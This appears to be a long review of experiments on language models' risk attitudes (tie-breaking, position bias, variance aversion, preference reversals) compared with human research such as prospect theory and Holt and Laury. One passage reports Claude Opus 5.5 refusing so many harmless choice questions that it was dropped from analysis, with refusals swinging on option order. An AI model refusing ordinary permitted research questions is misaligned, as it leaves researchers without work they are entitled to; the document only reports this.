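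The o3 answer that Payne prints does not establish whether the model made its choice before or after the tie-breaking step. OpenAI does not show users the full reasoning that o3 generates before it answers, so the step may explain a choice that the model had already made.

A better approach is to treat the model's stated reason as a prediction of its behaviour. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, describes testing this by building a new prompt around the factors a model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour follows. If o3 takes the sure thing because it is free of risk, it should still do so when that option is listed last and has a different label. Removing the sure thing would then show whether o3 prefers certainty or avoids variance. With only the coin flip and the long shot left, an aversion to variance would still favour the coin flip, but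 a preference for certainty would favour neither.

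## How models choose when expected values differ and option order is controlled

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two annual investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation (the square root of the variance). The models had to answer with one token, A or B. Even the safest portfolio had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so a preference for guaranteed returns could not explain any tendency to choose the safer one.

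### Paying for a smaller spread

The expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and the standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's attitude to risk using only menus in which neither portfolio had both the higher expected return and the lower standard deviation. On these menus, a model that used variance only to break ties would always choose the portfolio with the higher expected return.

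They showed every menu in both orders to separate the effect of the portfolios from that of their position. Suppose a model's score for answer A is 3 higher than its score for B, but 1 lower than its score for B after the portfolios swap places. The portfolios account for half the difference between the two gaps, (3 − (−1)) / 2 = 2, and position accounts for half their sum, (3 + (−1)) / 2 = 1.

The estimate of risk aversion is β, the penalty on a portfolio's average squared outcome. For a portfolio with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average squared outcome is μ² + σ², so the portfolio's value is

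V = μ − β(μ² + σ²).

GPT-4o's β was 0.007. A portfolio with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10 is therefore worth 10 − 0.007 × 200 = 8.6. For a portfolio with a standard deviation of 30 to be worth as much, its mean must satisfy

μ − 0.007(μ² + 900) = 8.6,

which gives about 16.9. GPT-4o would thus require a risk premium of 6.9 percentage points. The same calculation for the other models gives the following results.

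| Model | β | Mean needed at a standard deviation of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B and 14B | 0.003 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Gemma 4, GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 13.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 16.9 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.008 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 19.8 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.011 | 24.1 |

All twelve models were risk averse. A tie-breaking rule cannot account for this, because a model that was only breaking ties would switch to the riskier portfolio as soon as that portfolio's mean rose above 10.

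The sizes of the premiums are less certain than their direction. The last three lie outside the range of returns that the models were shown. The formula also becomes implausible for large gains, because x − βx² falls as the return x rises above 1/(2β), which is about 71% for GPT-4o and about 45% for Ministral 3. Returns that large would not be rare with standard deviations of up to 55%.

Small changes in wording also changed the estimates. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their sentences with a terse list of the same numbers, Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.009 to 0.00015. The mean it would need in the example above fell from nearly 20 to about 10.1, making it nearly risk-neutral. Ministral 3's β fell from 0.011 to 0.004 under both alternative wordings, so it was no longer an outlier. Gemma 4's β hardly changed. Every estimate for the seven open-weight models stayed above zero, but the original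 wording exaggerated the differences between them.

A β of 0.007 also cannot be applied directly to Payne's lotteries, because its effect depends on the units. If GPT-4o treated Payne's points like percentage points, it would take the sure 0.5 over the coin flip but switch once the coin flip's prize rose from 1 to about 1.004. Variance aversion that costs several percentage points of return on a volatile portfolio would therefore be almost impossible to distinguish from a tie-break at Payne's stakes.

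### Two identical portfolios

Buchanan and Foster also measured the effect of position alone, using menus in which A and B were the same portfolio. Their reflexivity score is 1 if a model divides its answers equally between the two labels and 0 if it always chooses the same one. GPT-4o scored 0.009, which means it chose one label about 99.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemma 4 scored 0.000 to three decimal places. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score, 0.836, a split of about 58% to 42%.

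Buchanan and Foster do not report which label GPT-4o favoured. The score does not measure direction, so GPT-4o may have favoured A for some portfolios and B for others. All the open-weight models except Gemma 4 leaned towards the first option, though Qwen 3 8B leaned the other way on a different sample of menus.

Payne always listed the sure thing first, and GPT-4o can answer almost unanimously even when the two options do not differ. This is the strongest reason to doubt that his counts for GPT-4o reflect any attitude to risk. The main difference between the experiments is that Payne asked for a full mathematical analysis, whereas the models here had to answer at once.

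However, having a model write out an explanation before it chooses does not reliably remove position bias. Buchanan and Foster tested this on four small open-weight models. They report each model's average bias across menus of different portfolios, in units of the model's scores. Converted to probabilities, the bias alone would have made Llama 3.1 8B choose the first of two otherwise equal options 54% of the time when it answered immediately and 93% when it explained itself first. The figure rose from 59% to 82% for Ministral 3 and from 67% to 89% for Gemma 2. For Qwen 3 8B it fell from 58% to 24%, which means the model then favoured the second option. All four models remained risk averse after the analysis corrected for position.

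Since Ge and colleagues found that order hardly affects reasoning models, this result says more about GPT-4o than about o3.

Position bias can also change how much risk a model takes. Buchanan and Foster report in their appendix that, when a higher return came with a higher risk, the open-weight models chose the same position in both orders in 14% of comparisons, so the order of the list determined which portfolio the user would get. This contradicts their main text, where they write that position bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the portfolios are the same.

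The number of options also affected choices. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others should not change how a model chooses between the original two. GPT-4o scored 0.301 on this test, where 1 would mean no effect. That score corresponds to a change in the odds between the original portfolios by a factor of about 5.6, which is enough to lower the rate at which a model picks its favourite of the two from 98% to 90%.

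### Training a model to a chosen risk attitude

If β describes something real about a model's choices, researchers should be able to give a model a known β and then recover it. Buchanan and Foster tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. For each training menu, they calculated how far apart the scores for A and B should be under a target β, then trained the model to bring its actual gap closer to that value.

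They trained one version to be almost risk-neutral and another to be moderately risk averse.

| Target β | β estimated on new menus | Mean needed at a standard deviation of 30 | Reflexivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 10.1 | 0.994 |
| 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 14.0 | 0.987 |

The training also penalised the model for favouring a label, which explains why both versions treated identical portfolios almost equally. The estimates closely matched the targets, which supports the measurement method and shows that training can change a model's risk attitude without a change to the prompt.

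The new menus used the same format as the training menus, so a model trained to be risk-neutral about returns and standard deviations might still choose the safer option in a story about a football match. Training also did not reliably help the model ignore a clearly worse third option. The original model scored 0.920 on that test, the almost risk-neutral version scored 0.948, and the more risk-averse version scored 0.800.

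### Gambles that are better, worse or exactly as good

Marks and Vollberg had models choose between a sure option and a gamble whose expected value was higher, lower or the same. This shows whether a model that takes the sure option when the expected values are equal also takes it when the gamble's is higher.

Each gamble had two equally likely outcomes, with amounts between 20p and £12. In a third of the questions, the model could win one amount or lose another, and the alternative was a guaranteed £0. The rest involved only gains or only losses. For each of nine models, Marks and Vollberg simulated 30 participants, who answered 90 questions each. The gamble was listed first in half of the questions. In about 570 questions per model, the two options had equal expected values.

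| Model | Took the gamble when it was better | When it was worse | When it was equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% | 22.7% |
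| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 10.8% |

All the models except GPT-4o mini usually took the sure option when the expected values were equal. The gamble appeared equally often in each position, so a simple preference for the first option cannot explain this.

GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick look alike in the last column, but they behaved very differently elsewhere. GPT-5-nano almost never chose the sure amount when the gamble had a higher expected value. Many of these gambles were only slightly better, since about half of the sure amounts in the questions involving only gains or only losses were within 20% of the gamble's expected value. Any risk premium that GPT-5-nano required must therefore have been small. Its choices, and to a lesser extent those of GPT-5.2, are consistent with using safety only to break ties between options of equal expected value.

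Llama 4 Maverick refused 68% of the gambles that had a higher expected value than the sure option, so its choices can't be explained as a way of breaking ties. An ordinary risk premium doesn't describe them well either, because improving the gamble had little effect on how often the model took it. None of the standard theories that Marks and Vollberg fitted predicted its choices well. The model seems to have favoured the sure option largely regardless of the amounts.

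Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B also turned down many better gambles, but they accepted some worse ones. Part of this is probably inconsistency, and part may come from pooling the results for gains and losses. A model that avoided risk for gains and sought it for losses, as people often do, would turn down some better gambles and accept some worse ones. The pooling also makes the last column hard to compare with Payne's result, since his lotteries never led to a loss.

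GPT-5-nano provides the clearest sign that how a model breaks ties can be separate from how it ranks unequal options. When Marks and Vollberg put a whole set of choices in one prompt instead of asking them separately, the model chose the gamble in 44% of ties, up from 14%. Its other choices barely changed, and it still took 99.1% of the better gambles and only 0.2% of the worse ones.

In the stock-trading version of the experiment, by contrast, GPT-5-nano refused all 184 gambles with equal expected values under both forms of presentation. In each of these gambles, the share price could rise or fall by the same amount, and the alternative was not to buy. A very slight dislike of losses would produce the same refusals, as would a habit of doing nothing without a reason to act. The consistent refusals are therefore weak evidence of an aversion to variance as such.

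### Where models switch to the safe option

Mikaelson and colleagues measured how large a sure amount must be before models choose it over a gamble. In their basic task, models chose between a 50% chance of 20 units and a sure amount that rose one unit at a time. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 switched to the sure amount at 7.57 units on average, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49.

GPT-4.1 therefore gave up more than 2 units of expected value for safety, a substantial risk premium. GPT-5.6's switching point of about 9.5, which Mikaelson and colleagues describe as perfect risk neutrality, means that it gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 10, where the expected values are equal. A model that chose the gamble in a tie would switch at about 10.5, and one that chose at random would switch at about 10.

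A tie-break in favour of the safe option would therefore produce the figure of 9.5. So would a risk premium of less than one unit, because the task included no sure amounts between 9 and 10.

Swapping the order of the options did not move the switching point of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol still took the certain option when the expected values were equal. For that model, this is the closest available equivalent to Payne's forced choice with the order controlled. The safe option was both certain and low in variance, so the result doesn't show which of the two the model responded to.

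Mikaelson and colleagues then varied who would receive the units. The table lists the switching points. The expected switching point is 9.5 if a model favors the safe option only when expected values are tied.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
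| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

A tie-break in favor of the safer option when expected values are equal is enough to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's choices in all three cases. When choosing for a person, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 took the gamble only if its expected value exceeded the safer option's by about 2 units, a fifth of the gamble's expected value. But the tie-break nearly fits Claude Opus 5's choices for another AI. The same model can therefore appear to give up expected value for safety or only to break ties, depending on who receives the payoff.

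Several models also became more risk-averse as payoffs grew. In another task, the gamble paid either 50% more or 50% less than its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value for safety at $10 million. Over the same range, this share rose from about 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 8B stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout.

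These rising premiums rule out the simplest kind of concave utility. A chooser whose utility is the square root of the payoff would give up 6.7% of the expected value at every scale, since multiplying both outcomes by a million doesn't change the percentage. The premiums also rule out the possibility that GPT-5.6 Sol, at the highest stakes, uses variance only to break ties between options with equal expected values. Payne's payoffs were at most 2 points, so his experiment could not have detected an aversion that appears only at high stakes.

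Realistic scenarios produced even larger premiums, but not always because of risk. In one, Claude Opus 5 had to choose how many of its decisions it could make without human review. It chose a guaranteed 14 in every 100 over an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. It wrote that it did not value making decisions independently for its own sake. If so, it did not give up an average of 31 decisions for the sake of certainty, because having more of them was not clearly better.

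Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many of the questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. Its refusals also depended on the order of the options. It refused the question about its own autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

Newer models were generally less responsive to such details, with Claude Opus 5 as the main exception. Mikaelson and colleagues used two other models to classify written explanations of choices that followed expected value, and found that 35% of GPT-4o's explanations and 93% of GPT-5.6's never engaged with the scenario. Older models also usually calculated the expected values correctly, but more often chose an option with a lower expected value because of the story. o3's differing answers to Payne's military stories fit this older pattern.

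### Models that lean towards the gamble

Not every model prefers the safe option. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, GPT-4o mini took 53.6% of the gambles that had a lower expected value than the safe option, and slightly more than half of those with an equal expected value. When choosing for itself in Mikaelson and colleagues' task, Llama 4 Maverick usually kept gambling when the sure amount matched the gamble's expected value of 10, whereas a model that broke ties towards safety would have taken the sure amount.

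Both models appear cautious in other experiments. GPT-4o mini was one of the twelve risk-averse models in the portfolio task, where the riskier portfolio in the example above would need a mean of 13.5 to match a mean of 10. Llama 4 Maverick rejected most of the better gambles that Marks and Vollberg offered, but was almost risk-neutral about sums of money from $10 to $10 million.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The portfolio task describes risk with a single number labelled "standard deviation", while the gambles list each outcome. Marks and Vollberg included losses, which Mikaelson and colleagues' basic task left out. The models may also have run with different settings. Whatever the cause, a label such as "risk averse" describes a model's choices in a particular task, and those choices do not predict even the direction of its choices in another.

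### Safer when choosing, riskier when pricing

A model's answers can also disagree when the gambles stay the same and only the question changes. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found this in people, using pairs of bets in which one offered a high chance of a modest prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. One such pair would be an 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32, both worth $8 on average. People often chose the bet with the likelier prize but set a higher selling price on the bet with the larger prize. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, because the choice and the prices imply opposite rankings.

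A 2026 experiment tested for the same effect in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of this kind, some with nearly equal expected values and some in which one bet was moderately better. Each model chose between the two bets and priced each one, all in separate conversations. The design balanced the order of the bets exactly. The models received 25,920 calls in total, including those for variations in format and for eight pairs in which one bet was plainly better.

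Let c be the share of choices in which a model takes the likelier prize, and v the probability that it prices that bet higher, with equal prices counting as half. The inconsistency rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

The first term covers the classic reversal, in which the model chooses the likelier prize but prices the larger one higher. The second covers the opposite reversal. If a model chooses the likelier prize 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, the reversal rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59%.

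| Reasoning setting | Inconsistency | Classic reversal | Opposite reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 48.4% | 38.9% | 9.5% |
| Highest | 30.7% | 25.4% | 5.3% |

Random answers to both questions would give an inconsistency rate of 50%, so the total rate at the lowest setting is not informative by itself. But random answers would also produce the two kinds of reversal equally often, and the classic kind was about four times as common as the other. The models were rarely inconsistent when one bet had both the higher probability and the larger prize, so they could compare bets in those cases.

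Tie-breaking may account for some of the classic reversals. If a model prices two bets equally, at their shared expected value, and always chooses the one with the more likely prize, then c is 1 and v is 0.5, because equal prices count as half. The inconsistency rate is 50%, all of it in the classic direction. Yet the model's choices would not contradict its prices, because it would only be using safety to settle a tie, as Payne's models may have done. Ties cannot explain the cases in which a model chose the bet with the more likely prize but put a clearly higher price on the bet with the larger prize.

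One explanation for those cases is that each question draws attention to a different feature of the bets. A price is an amount of money, so asking for one may lead the models to give more weight to the size of the prize, while asking for a direct choice may lead them to give more weight to the chance of winning. Another explanation is that the models learned the pattern from published research on preference reversals. More reasoning reduced the inconsistency in all four models, but the experiment could not show which explanation was right.

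Marks and Vollberg found a different gap between how models rate outcomes and how they choose between them. They asked models to rate how happy they would be to win various amounts of money. When GPT-5-nano rated each amount separately, its ratings were roughly proportional to the amount raised to the power 0.2, an extremely concave function. A chooser with that utility function would prefer a sure 32p to an even chance of £10 or nothing, but GPT-5-nano's choices followed expected value almost perfectly. When it rated all the amounts together, its ratings became nearly proportional to the money.

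These results suggest that models have regular tendencies that depend on the kind of question, rather than one stable preference about risk. Models repeatedly favour the likelier prize when choosing between options and the larger prize when pricing them, a pattern that random error in measuring a single preference would not produce. Some of these tendencies are strong enough to look like a fixed preference when an experimenter uses only one kind of question.

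None of these experiments included o3, and Payne asked his models only to choose. Asking them to price each of his three lotteries separately would help to interpret those choices. If the models choose the sure thing only to break a tie, they should price all three lotteries at 0.5. If they are risk averse in the ordinary sense, they should price the coin flip and the long shot lower. If they price the long shot highest but still choose the sure thing when forced to choose, that would be a preference reversal.

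## How the models' choices compare with human risk aversion

Payne sums up the models' choice of the sure thing with the proverb that a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush. He argues that models acquire human heuristics along with human language. People favour certainty in questions much like his, but they also give up money for it, differ from one another and often gamble instead when the outcomes are losses.

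### Certain gains and certain losses

In their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky asked students and university staff hypothetical questions about money. The sums were in Israeli pounds, and a typical family then took home about 3,000 a month. One group imagined having just received 1,000 and chose between a further 500 for certain and a 50% chance of a further 1,000. Both options had the same expected value, as in Payne's experiment, and 84% took the certain 500.

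Another group imagined having received 2,000 and chose between a certain loss of 500 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. This time 69% gambled. Both groups faced the same final amounts, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. People who cared only about the final amount would have made the same choice in both cases.

Tversky and Kahneman found a similar change in 1981 with their framing problem about 600 lives. When they described how many people each programme would save, 72% of respondents chose the certain option. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, 22% did.

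The certainty effect is clearest when the certain option is worth less on average than the gamble. In their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky found that 80% of respondents preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, which is worth 3,200 on average. When they reduced the chances to 25% for 3,000 and 20% for 4,000, 65% preferred the gamble on 4,000. When the choice involved losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses more on average.

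Prospect theory accounts for these answers by transforming both the money and the probabilities. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, a lottery that pays x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has the value

w(p) × v(x).

The value function v is x^0.88 for gains and −2.25 × |x|^0.88 for losses. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss count for more than twice as much as an equal gain, which psychologists call loss aversion. The weighting function is

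w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains, it turns a probability of 50% into a weight of 0.42 and a probability of 25% into a weight of 0.29, while a certain outcome keeps its full weight of 1.

The table shows the sure amounts these formulas give for Payne's options. The last column replaces each gain with a loss of the same size.

| Option | As a gain, as good as a certain gain of | As a loss, as bad as a certain loss of |
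|---|---|---|
| Certain 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% chance of 1 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 25% chance of 2 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

For gains, Tversky and Kahneman's parameters make the long shot almost as good as the sure thing and clearly better than the coin flip, whereas a variance-averse chooser would rank it last. The parameters come from the median answers of 25 graduate students, and small changes in them could put the long shot first. A group of people facing Payne's three options would therefore probably split between the sure thing and the long shot. GPT-4o and o3 never chose the long shot in the forced condition.

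### What people give up for safety

Economists often measure risk aversion with a price list, a series of choices in which one option gradually improves. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, used ten choices. Option A paid either $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier option B paid either $3.85 or $0.10. Each option's chance of paying its higher amount was 10% in the first row and rose by 10 percentage points per row, so in the last row B paid $3.85 for certain.

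In the fourth row, A is worth 16 cents more than B on average. In the fifth, B is worth 18 cents more, and in the sixth 51 cents more. A risk-neutral person therefore chooses A four times and then switches to B, while a person whose utility is the square root of the payoff chooses A six times.

| Times the participant chose A | Real payoffs of a few dollars | Imaginary payoffs 20 times as large | Real payoffs 20 times as large |
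|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 (risk-seeking) | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| 4 (about risk-neutral) | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 (slightly risk-averse) | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 or more (clearly risk-averse) | 40% | 40% | 62% |

Even at the lowest stakes, about two thirds of the participants were risk averse. Someone who takes A in the sixth row gives up 51 cents, more than a fifth of the other option's expected payoff of $2.35. The certainty effect cannot explain this caution, because neither option is certain in the first nine rows.

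Participants became much more cautious when Holt and Laury multiplied the payoffs by 20 and paid them in cash, but multiplying imaginary payoffs by 20, 50 or 90 made little difference. Language models receive no payoffs, so people's hypothetical choices are the fairest comparison. Yet several of the models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested became more cautious as imaginary stakes rose. The largest of those stakes were far beyond anything Holt and Laury tried, so people might also become more cautious with imaginary sums that large.

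### Rival accounts of human caution

Concave utility can explain Holt and Laury's results, but only if relative risk aversion rises with the stakes. It is less able to explain why people refuse small bets. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin considered a person who, at every level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If concave utility of wealth is the only reason, that person must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so people who refuse small bets must usually have some other reason.

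Probability weighting avoids Rabin's problem by attributing caution to how people weigh chances. It holds that people give small chances too much weight, so it also predicts that they will gamble on unlikely prizes. Together with the reversal for losses, this produces what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern: people avoid risk for likely gains and unlikely losses, and seek it for unlikely gains and likely losses.

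Elke Weber, Sharoni Shafir and Ann-Renée Blais proposed in 2004 that choices under risk depend on an option's spread relative to its average payoff. Their measure, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the expected value. It is 0 for Payne's sure thing, 1 for the coin flip and about 1.73 for the long shot, so it puts the options in the same order as variance does. Adding 10 points to every outcome would leave the variances unchanged but lower the coefficients of the two gambles to about 0.05 and 0.08. A chooser sensitive to relative spread would then hardly distinguish the three options.

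Weber and colleagues pooled earlier experiments on foraging birds and insects and found that the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) predicted the animals' choices far better than variance did. Its advantage was smaller in pooled experiments on people, but became large again when people learned about the options by sampling them repeatedly, as animals do. Payne's models received the probabilities in a prompt, which is closer to the human experiments where the coefficient of variation had a smaller advantage.

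A fourth account needs no dislike of risk at all. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, imagine a person who wants only to maximise expected wealth but has an imprecise sense of numbers. When the person reads a probability p, the mind registers a noisy version of it, r. The best estimate of p then lies somewhere between r and the probabilities that are usual in such questions. If the person perceives the prize X exactly, the lottery is worth

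C = E[p | r] × X,

where E[p | r] is the average probability that would produce the reading r.

Suppose this estimate typically lies a fifth of the way from the true probability towards 50%. The person then treats a 90% chance as 82% and a 10% chance as 18%. If the prize is $25, the person values the 90% chance at $20.50, below its expected value of $22.50, and the 10% chance at $4.50, above its expected value of $2.50. The person therefore appears to avoid risk in the first case and seek it in the second. With losses, the same errors make the person appear to seek risk at 90% and avoid it at 10%, which completes the fourfold pattern.

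Khaw and colleagues tested a fuller version of the model on 28 people, who said what they would pay for lotteries that appeared several times in random order. Prizes and probabilities varied independently. The bids followed the fourfold pattern and were a smaller share of a lottery's expected value when its prize was larger. The version that fitted best assumed noise in how people perceive the probability, the prize and the range of possible bids.

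Noise in the bids also helps explain why people appear to have different attitudes to risk when they choose and when they name a price. The 2026 preference-reversal experiment found a similar split in language models, though the cause may be different.

Imprecise perception is a poor explanation for o3's forced choice in Payne's paper, because o3 had already calculated all three expected values correctly. This explanation is more plausible when a model must answer immediately, as in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio task.

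### Caution without risk

If people misjudge lotteries because the calculation is difficult, they should also misjudge a riskless payment that is equally hard to calculate. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 were empty. The lottery version paid the contents of one box drawn at random, while the "deterministic mirror" paid the average of all 100 boxes. The mirror therefore paid a guaranteed $22.50, and valuing it at any other amount is a mistake that can only lose money.

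In the main experiment, 184 people each valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. They undervalued mirrors that matched likely gains and overvalued those that matched unlikely ones, about as strongly as they did with the lotteries. For losses, the pattern reversed for both lotteries and mirrors. People who made larger errors with lotteries tended to make larger errors with mirrors. Oprea concludes that much apparent risk aversion comes from mistakes people make when something's value is hard to work out.

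Critics soon questioned whether the participants had understood the task. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that 75% of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. The similarity between lotteries and mirrors was due to these participants. They also broke a basic rule of consistency 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier experiments. Valuing a 75% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same prize, for example, breaks this rule.

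In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the effect disappears among the remaining 25% only in the median. The mean valuations of the mirrors still follow the pattern, and statistical tests that do not depend on the mean still detect it. A pattern in the mean but not the median could arise if most careful participants valued the mirrors about correctly and a minority made large errors in the predicted direction. Complexity would then be a cause of some people's apparent caution, but not the typical cause.

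Simonsohn, writing on the research methods blog Data Colada, also objects that Oprea does not explain how complexity would produce the same predictions as prospect theory. Khaw and colleagues' model is one possible explanation, because an imprecise sense of numbers would distort a guaranteed 90% of $25 in the same way as a 90% chance of $25. In his *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea says he does not reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour. The dispute is over whether the behaviour it describes reflects what people want.

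The models' forced choices probably weren't caused by difficulty of calculation, because both models nearly always judged the options equal when they were free to say so. But the sure thing was still the simplest option to describe. An experimenter could test whether that mattered by replacing the coin flip with a "mirror", a guaranteed payment described as half of 1 point, which has no variance but requires a calculation. If a model still always took the plain 0.5, whichever option came first, it would be responding to something other than risk.

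### Paying, varying and reversing

Like most people choosing between gains, the models in Payne's forced condition tended to choose the sure option. But they gave up no expected value by doing so, so their choices cannot be compared with those of the many participants in Holt and Laury's study who gave up 51 cents in expected value for a safer option. Results are mixed in tests where the safer option has a lower expected value. Some 2026 models chose the riskier option only when its expected value was substantially higher, while others chose it when the difference was almost zero.

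The lack of variation in Payne's results is harder to interpret. About a third of Holt and Laury's participants were risk-neutral or risk-seeking, while Payne's models chose the sure thing in all 399 valid forced choices. However, Payne tested only two models, and repeated runs of one model resemble one person answering many times. The models were more consistent than individual people, since most of Agranov and Ortoleva's students changed their answers when the same hard question was repeated. A comparison with a group of people would need many models. Marks and Vollberg tested nine, which took the gamble in about 11% to 57% of ties, depending on the model.

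Researchers can also make one model behave like different individuals. *More Than Just Style* (2026) compares versions of the same model with contrasting personality preferences, labelled T and F after the thinking and feeling types of the Myers–Briggs test. In three of four models, the T version chose the lower-variance option more often than the F version. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the calculated expected payoffs to otherwise identical questions changed 82.5% of the T version's choices and 50% of the F version's. One model can therefore show several attitudes to risk, and because Payne's prompt described no person, it sampled only the model's default attitude.

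Payne's symbolic loss version also gave the models little opportunity to reverse their preference, because none of its actions could make the position worse. In Kahneman and Tversky's loss question, every outcome was a loss or no change. A stronger test would offer a choice between a guaranteed change of −0.5, a 50% chance of −1 and a 25% chance of −2, and leave out the rule that the value of a change equals its size. Based on Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 figures, people would tend to choose the 50% chance of −1.

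Payne's stories produced more human-like reversals. In a story about a naval dispute, the five models together chose the safe option, negotiating, in 54.6% of answers when the wording described an opportunity and 24.2% when it described a threat. In a border dispute, the share fell from 67.5% to 25.2%. In nearly all the other answers, the models chose to match the opponent's forces, which had the same odds as the coin flip.

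In the career story, the models took more risk for gains, which goes against prospect theory. That alone does not make the models unlike people, whose caution can also vary with the scenario. Payne cites Hermanns and Kokot (2023), who found that people in seven European countries were more cautious in health scenarios than in equivalent scenarios about a bomb.

The wording also affected GPT-4o's choices in Chandramouli and Gernand's emergency scenarios. Its share of safe choices fell from 100% when outcomes were described as gains to 59% when they were described as losses. Among Tversky and Kahneman's respondents, that share fell from 72% to 22%. The two drops are similar in size, but with the loss wording most people gambled, while GPT-4o still chose the safe option more often than not.

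Loss aversion is weaker in the models than in people. Marks and Vollberg estimated how heavily a loss counts relative to an equal gain. Their estimates for the nine models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. For GPT-5-nano, a closer analysis gave 1.005 to 1.04. In people, Tversky and Kahneman estimated the factor at 2.25, and a recent analysis of many experiments found about 1.96. If value is proportional to money, a person with a factor of 2.25 needs a possible gain of £22.50 to accept an even chance of losing £10, while GPT-5-nano would need at most £10.40.

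Prospect theory fitted the choices of eight of the nine models better than the other theories that Marks and Vollberg tried. This is limited evidence that the models have a human-like psychology. The theory has adjustable parameters for value, probability and losses, and it did well partly because it could account for a preference for the sure option when expected values were equal.

### More rational than people, or more like them

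Payne's claim that models share human heuristics seems to conflict with a finding about GPT-4o, one of the five models he tested. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and four other models what people would choose in 9,831 problems about gambles, each of which at least 15 people had answered. The order of the options varied, and in one condition the models wrote out their reasoning first.

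When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o predict people's choices using written reasoning, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of higher expected value. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that option. When GPT-4o was told to make the choices itself, as a participant would, the correlation was 0.90. Its predictions came closer to human choices when they asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

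When the models answered without written reasoning, their choices were noisier and matched neither people's choices nor expected value well. GPT-4 Turbo's answers fitted a mixture of two patterns, one that used the probabilities correctly and one that ignored them.

Like language models, people assume that others choose more rationally than they really do. Liu and colleagues also asked models to infer what someone likes from what they chose. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, because both treated the chooser as rational. GPT-4o thus captured how people interpret others' choices better than it captured the choices people make themselves.

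Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, reached a conclusion that seems to support Payne. They gave twelve models classic psychology questions, including the pair about receiving 1,000 or 2,000. Six questions were about preferences and ten were about beliefs, such as judgments of probability.

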